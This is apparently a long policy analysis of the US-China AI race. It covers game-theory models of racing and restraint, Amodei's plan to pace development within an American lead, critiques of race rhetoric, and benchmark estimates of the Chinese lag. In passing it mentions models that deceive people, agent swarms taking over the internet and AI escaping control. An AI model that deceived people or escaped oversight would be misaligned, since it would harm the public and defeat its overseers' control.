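Racing is better for the United States whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back does not help unless somebody can enforce it, because each side does better by breaking it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, sees the same temptation among companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

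Racing alone is worth 4 in this table on the assumption that the country doing it gets a system it can control. Suppose instead that a system built in a hurry is likely to harm its builder too, so that racing alone is worth only 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States now gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement, so joint restraint is stable. Joint racing is also stable, because a country that shows restraint while the other races still gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and what each side does depends on what it expects of the other. If p is the probability that China shows restraint, the United States gets 3p on average by showing restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, by racing. Restraint is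 better when p is more than one half.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the payoffs. Trump thinks the dangers "won't happen", so he is presumably playing the first game. Amodei thinks they might, which puts him closer to the second. But the second table supports an agreement with China much better than it supports American restraint alone, because somebody who is sure that China will race should still want to race.

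That changes if a catastrophe would hurt everyone, whoever caused it. In the first table, racing gains the United States one point whatever China does. Suppose those payoffs leave out the risk of catastrophe, and that each country that races adds an independent 15% chance of one, a figure borrowed from Roussel and colleagues' model. If China restrains, American racing raises the risk from zero to 15%, so the United States gains from racing only if it would lose less than about 6.7 points in a catastrophe (1 / 0.15). If China races, American racing raises the risk from 15% to about 28%, and the threshold rises to about 7.8 points. With a loss of 10 points, the United States would therefore do better to hold back even if China does not.

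Whether racing is worth it for the United States depends heavily on how much danger it adds. Sacks's remark that Chinese models will soon have the same hacking abilities implies that American racing adds very little, in which case it is worth it unless a catastrophe would do enormous harm. Someone who thinks the first country to build a dangerous system creates most of the risk, and that the United States will probably be first, should reach the opposite conclusion.

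The game also leaves out the American lead. Both sides start level and can only race or restrain completely, so a country that slows down for two months gets the same payoff of 0 as one that gives up for good.

### A lead that compounds

The best version of the argument assumes that AI will speed up AI research. Better models help their developers build the next models sooner, and those help even more. A small lead could then grow so large that whoever is in second place might never catch up. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reproduces Sacks's September post, which mentions the companies' claim that this process would widen the lead.

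An invented example shows how it could happen. The leader makes the first year's worth of progress, measured at today's speed, in 12 months, the second in 6, the third in 3 and the fourth in 1.5. The follower goes through the same stages six months later.

| Month | Leader's progress (years' worth) | Follower's progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
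| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

The follower stays six months behind throughout, but by the end those six months equal more than two years of progress at the old speed. The leader might use that advantage to stop the follower from catching up, for example by disabling its computers. If the leader had paused for six months at the start, the two would have been level, and a slightly longer pause would have put the follower ahead. The claim that "every month counts" is therefore much more serious here than in an ordinary technological competition.

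The same acceleration makes winning more dangerous. A three-month safety test would take a quarter of the first stage in the example, but it would last twice as long as the fourth stage. The leader would have to shorten its tests or give up much of its advantage, just as its systems were becoming more powerful and doing more of the research. According to The Straits Times, Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet.

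Compounding therefore makes winning more valuable only for a country that can still control what it has built. Trump's answer, that winning would help address the risks, assumes that the United States would first get through the fastest and least supervised part of the race. If the danger arises during that part, winning would come too late to address it.

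## The case for holding the rival back and slowing within the lead

Amodei accepts much of the case against restriction. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. But he also thought American developers would need time to make their own systems safe. He proposed slowing China with export controls, then using part of the longer American lead to develop more carefully.

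He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead on safety and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he argued, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China might use them to dominate the United States.

A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Amodei thought some of both would be needed, but acceleration leaves less time for care, so he wanted to rely on controls as much as possible. He thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but the controls would not have to work forever because he thought the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030. He admitted that the plan was a guess and might be futile.

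### From millions of chips to pacing

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei had predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and Amodei feared that China would then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China could not get them, the world would be "unipolar", and only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while.

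DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not change his mind. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion dollars' worth.

The essay justified the controls on military grounds and did not propose slowing down at home. By May 2026 his company, Anthropic, had a target for the lead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. China would then not match a major American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

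In the paper's bad scenario, Washington does nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind in 2028. Anthropic expects companies in such a close race to release models without careful testing, and governments to avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also thinks talks with China about safety will go best if the United States has a large lead.

None of this would slow American developers. Amodei did not call for slowing them until September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could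 greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have. Anthropic has committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
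3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Until China joins in, the United States can slow down only as much as its lead allows. Amodei therefore wants a lead "as large as possible". According to NDTV, he asked policymakers for much the same limits on chips and distillation as Anthropic's paper did.

The table shows how much time this would gain if Chinese developers carried on at their old speed. The middle column uses the proportion from Amodei's 2025 example, in which the United States gives up a quarter of its lead.

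| American lead | Delay if the US spends a quarter | Delay if the US spends all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (80,000 Hours' estimate for 2026) | 1.6 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months (Anthropic's lower target) | 3 months | 12 months |
| 24 months (Anthropic's upper target) | 6 months | 24 months |

Even giving up its entire 2026 lead would not have gained the United States an extra year. To get that year, Amodei would need a much longer lead, an agreement with China, or Chinese developers who slow down because they have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats the last possibility as plausible and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

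### Why a lead makes room for safety

A simple mathematical model supports Amodei's intuition that close races are dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

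A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

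- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- Undercutting the leader is worth almost *s* − Δ.

Undercutting does not pay if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it settles at:

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because winning that way is worth 0.3 and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3.

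At full enmity, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 to be equally safe. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 therefore improves safety as much as making the lead two and a half times as large. Amodei's strategy concentrates on the lead, but Armstrong and colleagues also recommend reducing enmity, for example by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

The model gives both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the result. If the United States leads, its safety depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American success would be, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. Amodei wrote in 2025 that everyone, including China, should enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. If Beijing believed it would share in those benefits, it would have less reason to race. Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, in which Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a few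 autocracies, seems likely to give Beijing more reason to race.

Δ also measures the lead over the second-place company, which may not be Chinese. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two are racing each other, holding China back does not make the leader safer. Chip controls can improve safety only if American companies also stop racing one another, so Amodei's argument requires a domestic restriction as well. He told ChinaTalk that a single law could bind all the Western companies, but that he saw no equivalent between the United States and China.

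The model can't be used to work out how many months of lead are enough, because it measures a lead relative to how much a team gains by dropping its precautions, and nobody knows how to convert months into that unit. It also implies that knowing the size of the gap can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is one half if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and two-thirds if both teams know both. Public benchmarks put American and Chinese developers closer to the second case.

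### How far ahead is far enough

People in Washington told Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, that the United States should first get further ahead and could then slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far ahead it would need to be, nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better.

Qian thinks this is largely a matter of anxiety. General measures of capability have kept showing China behind, so people point to other things that might soon let it catch up. For instance, they cite China's electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States, although electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks. She warns that if any Chinese strength is a reason to wait, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

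Amodei can fairly answer the charge that he is putting off pacing by saying that he wants to begin now, within whatever lead exists. But aiming for a lead "as large as possible" gives a government no point at which to stop widening it, and officials who dislike regulation can adopt that half of his plan and ignore the rest.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, suggests a better way to define a sufficient lead. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that a lead matters if it changes what one country can do to another, as when one side can launch cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from. On that view, the United States could slow down as long as China would not gain a capability that Americans had no defence against. Whether China would gain one is hard to measure, but the question could at least be answered.

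In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) measures the lead in compute and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. American developers could, for example, use twice as much compute for research as China does and devote the rest to safety and security. That rule has a definite stopping point, but applying it requires knowing how much compute China has.

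The size of the American lead can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured by compute or by models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, well over the six to nine months that Sacks claimed for American models. Some of the difference may come from copying and theft. Parrack warns that an American lead is an illusion if China can steal the models or the research behind them, and wants the United States to use some of the time it gains by pacing to improve security.

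### Controls and hostility

Export controls may increase both the lead and enmity. Suppose they raise the lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model from 0.2 to 0.3, but raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. Safety then falls from 0.5 to about 0.38. The controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

The reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that this is a real danger. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, but Beijing does have practical ways to retaliate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington had to be careful because China could restrict exports of rare earths and American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

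Anthropic answers that a commanding lead would deter aggression and give the United States leverage to make Beijing cooperate. The model offers some support for this if the lead is large enough. The leader can be completely safe once the lead, Δ, is at least as large as the level of hostility, *e*, and further hostility makes no difference until *e* exceeds Δ.

The follower in the model can only race or lose, but Bauschard worries that a real one could do something else. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic regards the lead as breathing room, but China could see the same period as its last chance to act. Nobody can put a reliable probability on this, but the risk becomes more serious as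 the lead grows, which is a reason to doubt that the lead should be as large as possible.

### The companies that would gain

Anthropic would benefit commercially from chip controls and limits on distillation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage" does little to address that concern.

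Companies on the other side have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have used the race with China to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Nvidia would sell more chips without export controls. Since firms make money from both answers, we cannot tell from their motives which one is right.

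Karpf's objection is more useful as an argument about who should decide. It applies most strongly to a private agreement in which the leading companies set the pace for everyone, including their smaller competitors, and much less to a law that a legislature writes and a regulator enforces, although the companies would no doubt lobby over the details.

### A lead spent on going faster

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. Real governments and companies may care a great deal about the margin. In January 2025 Amodei hoped that a temporary American lead could grow into a durable one. Anthropic's paper of May 2026 calls that year a likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI", and in its good scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028. Qian notes that one way to widen the gap is recursive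 self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and Amodei now wants to slow that process.

Supporters of the controls have not agreed to use the lead to slow down for safety. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, called for tighter controls within days of R1's release. Yet FAI's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) also argued that safety regimes based on licensing the release of models were "likely doomed to fail", because models of that generation would soon be cheap and widespread. Trump likewise keeps controls on the best chips while refusing to slow down. Washington could therefore follow the part of Amodei's strategy that holds the rival back without ever following the part that slows development at home.

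Congress could reduce that danger by passing chip controls and pacing rules together, so that nobody had to trust a future government to slow down once it was comfortably ahead. Parrack sees another reason for hope in the possibility that pacing would slow development little or not at all. He points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A company that cared only about speed might therefore choose a steadier pace, though one company's bad year is weak evidence that it would.

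## The case that the race is overstated and restraint is possible

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that the United States must slow down before it loses control of AI, but can't because China won't.

Amodei accepts most of this and wants to hold China back with chip controls. Others reject more of it. Some doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. Some think winning such a race would not make the winner safer. Others think the United States could regulate its own developers, without any agreement, and still keep its position. These views are compatible, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

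### What China is trying to win

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and say that Beijing, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as though it wants to reach superintelligence first.

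In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) thinks China wants to lead the world in AI, but mainly by getting other countries to use its systems. That would explain why it favours cheap, open-weight models that it can export.

The argument assumes that a government set on superintelligence would show it. But the Chinese government deliberates in private, so outsiders have to infer what it wants from speeches and rules, and they reach different conclusions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, finds an American-style race mentality in Beijing too. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance.

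Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is weakest where it uses who tells the story of a race to judge whether the story is true. American companies have plenty to gain from a race with China, but they could profit just as easily if the race were real.

### How talk of a race can start one

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared what officials and ordinary internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1. They describe a loop in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to the results as proof of the race.

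American officials concluded from DeepSeek's success with H800 chips that the export controls leaked and needed tightening, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, concluded that the blockade had failed. Internet users were less interested in who was winning. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

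Rendall and colleagues worry that the loop will draw China in. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. A Chinese official who read the recommendation could reasonably decide that China needed such a programme too.

The loop shows how belief in a race could outlive the evidence for it, but governments also spend money to counter real rivals and cite the results. The loop is also a problem for people who call the race a fiction, because if rhetoric can start a race, several years of it may already have started one.

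### What the winner would get

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) begin with two assumptions that could motivate the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A country that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to attack first. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. And a government that could overpower every foreign enemy could probably overpower its own citizens, which would threaten liberal democracy.

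Suppose, to use invented numbers, that if the United States races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, a 90% chance of avoiding a war on the way and an 85% chance of controlling the result. If these chances are independent, it has only a 61% chance of achieving all three. But it has to compare that with what would happen if it held back. If China raced on alone, much of the danger would remain and the United States would have little chance of winning.

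Katzke and Futerman therefore make a stronger case for an agreement than for one country stopping alone. They treat the problem as one of trust, as in the stag hunt, and conclude that cooperation is achievable. That conclusion is the easiest part of their argument to attack, because each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

The risk of war is also debatable. Rendall and colleagues share the concern but note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that two nuclear powers are unlikely to fight over research that looks harmless. They think war could become more likely if one country's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

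They argue that a race has three dangers: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or AI could escape everyone's control. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, much as Amodei does, that a healthy lead would leave time for safety. They object that his plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking and Washington cares about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about safety.

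One argument for cooperation is that no country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so any country that learns how to control it should share the method. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

The argument for sharing safety methods with rivals is weakest in assuming that they would use them. The Soviet Union could lock its warheads without making its arsenal less powerful. A safety method that delayed a developer by several months would be much less welcome in a close race, though one that took little time or money might spread quickly.

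### Regulating without an agreement

Abiri supposes for the sake of argument that the two countries are competing, and asks whether deregulation would help either of them. He says it would do so only if three things were true:

- A burst of speed now produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first adds more security than careless deployment takes away.

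He thinks all three are false. He disputes the idea of a lasting lead with data from Chatbot Arena, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But those figures stop a month after R1, and Chinese developers have not caught up since. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put them about six and a half months behind in late 2026. The American lead seems to be short but renewable as long as American developers keep advancing, which is a reason to be careful about slowing down.

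Abiri argues that rules need not slow developers much, using examples from other industries, including the drug approvals that Sacks treats as a warning. A 1992 law and later reforms modernised the process, and the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. That is still longer than the six to nine months that Sacks gives for the entire American lead. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. He says the Dodd-Frank banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

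The main weakness of his case is that most of his examples are rules meant to add safety without causing much delay, so they support testing and audits better than they support pacing.

China has its own binding rules. Abiri, drawing on Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that Baidu had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, also says that Chinese companies delayed models by three to six months in 2023. But he says approval has since become more like registration, and companies spend most of their compliance time on political and social content. Censorship rules like these are poor evidence that Beijing would slow frontier research for safety.

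### Six supposed Chinese advantages

In December 2026 Qian examined six advantages that people expect to help China catch up: talent, electricity, data, commercial use, open-weight models and widespread adoption. She argues that most have little to do with frontier capability and so would not help China much during an American slowdown.

Qian cites research on 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions six years later. She says Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. But 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. Qian's figure can't reflect that change because everyone in the sample had already left China.

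China's supply of researchers is therefore probably growing faster than her figure suggests. But Chinese developers may be short of chips rather than researchers. Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, cites a Chinese news report that engineers now find it harder to get jobs at the country's AI companies. Without more chips, extra researchers could not run many more experiments.

China's electricity supply is much larger than that of the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian sees chips and memory as the real bottleneck. The compute figures support her view. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and even Parrack's estimate of nine times would be very odd if electricity were the main constraint.

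Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but China still needs enough of those chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity is limited. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases in late 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips.

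Qian disputes the expectation that China's surveillance system will give it more training data. She says developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet, and that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Raw data also matters less than it used to. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which needs more specialised data, would rise from 5% to 55%.

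The other three claims are about what happens after somebody has built a model. Their proponents argue that the United States leads at the frontier and China at everything else, so slowing down would give up the only American advantage. Qian thinks they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or generalize from a few examples to the whole country.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, believes AI still plays a fairly small part in daily life in China. He cites an estimate that it has reached 15% of the catering industry, though the same source expects 50% by 2028.

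The claim that China leads in open-weight models is largely right. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* says that Chinese models are the basis for about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* described growing use of Chinese models in the United States as early as December 2025. But China gained this lead while American developers were working at full speed and keeping their best models closed, so a slowdown did not cause it. A slowdown could widen the lead if the free Chinese models came close enough to the best American ones for customers to switch.

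### If China changes its mind

Opponents of restriction can accept much of this and still refuse to slow down, because nobody outside Beijing knows what China's leaders intend, and those leaders can change their minds. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi called for openness as well as security and control in a single speech in July 2026. Thompson recalls that several experts insisted "for a long time" that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", or convinced of the importance of AGI. An American policy based on that belief would have to change as soon as the belief stopped being true.

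A country that is behind may also start racing only after it sees what the leader has built. The Soviet atomic programme was small until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Stalin made it a top priority within weeks, and Soviet scientists, helped by stolen American designs, tested a bomb four years later. A Chinese government that mostly wants cheap models and better factories could react the same way if an American system visibly changed the balance of power.

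Wrongly trusting China to hold back could be very costly, but so could racing against a country that would have held back. Let *L* be what the United States loses by holding back while China races, compared with racing too. Let *R* be what it loses by racing when China would have held back. If *q* is the probability that China races, holding back is better when:

*q* < *R* / (*L* + *R*)

If *L* is four times *R*, the United States should hold back only if it thinks the chance that China will race is below 20%. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. Trump, who expects little danger from AI, presumably puts *R* close to zero. Rendall and colleagues think a race could end in human extinction, so they would put *R* very high. They would also put *L* lower than Trump does, since American racing adds to the danger even when China is racing too.

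*L* also depends on how quickly China could speed up and how soon Americans would notice. If China has a ninth or a sixteenth of American compute, a decision in Beijing to speed up would not immediately produce much faster progress, and the United States could abandon a short slowdown before losing its whole lead. The risk of regulating alone therefore depends less on China's intentions, at least until China gets many more chips or finds a way to manage with those it has.

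## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about one to nine months. Much of the spread arises because people measure the lead differently. The better general measures mostly put the best Chinese models five to eight months behind.

### Looking backwards and looking forwards

A gap in months usually measures how long ago the best American models matched today's best Chinese model. It is harder to determine how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American frontier, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the forward-looking gap. The two gaps are the same if both sides advance at the same steady speed. If Chinese developers are slower, the forward-looking gap is longer.

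The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown because it is how long American developers could stop advancing before someone caught up. But it's a forecast that depends on how many chips Chinese developers will have and how much they can still copy. Calculating the backward-looking gap takes only scores and release dates, which is probably why most people quote it.

Either gap requires a measure of general capability. The most useful public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school exams. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope:

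predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 158 should score 83%, and one at 142 should score 17%. Epoch AI's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests, and a test that every good model passes does little to separate them. However, a single number hides differences between subjects. For example, a Chinese model can match the frontier in programming but be far behind it in mathematics.

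Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American score was last no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4.

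The index also shows how long Chinese developers took to reach some past American frontiers. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| American model (score) | Released | First Chinese model to equal or beat it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (136.6) | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (139.7), January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 (142.7) | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking (144.8), July 2025 | 7.2 |
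| o3 (147.1) | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (150.9), April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6), May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | December 2025 | Kimi K3 (157.3), July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | At least 5.9 |

R1, the release that caused the panic of January 2025, was the quickest catch-up in the table, but it still scored three points below the full o1. Chinese developers haven't clearly become faster or slower at catching up since. The scores are uncertain by about two points either way, which can shift a catch-up date by months. If a score within one point counts as equal, Kimi K2 Thinking had already matched o3 in November 2025, after 6.7 months rather than 9.4.

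### Four months or seven

A second Epoch AI estimate compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, though Alibaba keeps some Qwen models closed and some American companies publish weights. The open models were four months behind on average and eight ECI points behind. But the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, so eight points should equal about seven months (8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9), which seems to contradict the four-month figure.

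Most of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and treated an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When it instead required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew from four months to six.

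The rest probably comes from dividing points by an annual rate, which assumes steady progress. The frontier actually stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when somebody releases a better model.

On 1 March 2026, for example, the best open model was Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on the version of the index that Epoch AI used for this estimate. The best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6.

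| Method | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Points divided by the trend | 8.4 points at 14 a year | 7.2 months |
| Strict comparison | Time since GPT-5 (150.0) passed K2.5's score, in August 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Lenient comparison | K2.5 counts as level with GPT-5, so time since Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5's level, in November 2025 | 3.4 months |

The lenient comparison is reasonable because K2.5's true score could easily have been above 150. But a model with a less certain score might plausibly equal a wider range of older models, so poor data makes the gap look smaller. Four months is therefore better read as a lower bound for that period, and six or seven months as the central estimate.

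### The American government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, some of them private. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every test, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates".

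That December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model was only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but solved only 40% of one set of hacking tasks, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. It also trailed Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older, in hacking and software engineering. CAISI did not give an overall gap in months for either evaluation.

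CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
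| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

CAISI also used item response theory, but in a simpler form in which each task has a difficulty but no slope. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by about 12. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

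CAISI works for a government that wants to show American models winning, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI independently scored V4 Pro at 149.2 on its index, just below GPT-5. The agreement between CAISI and Epoch AI is good evidence that V4 Pro was well behind the frontier.

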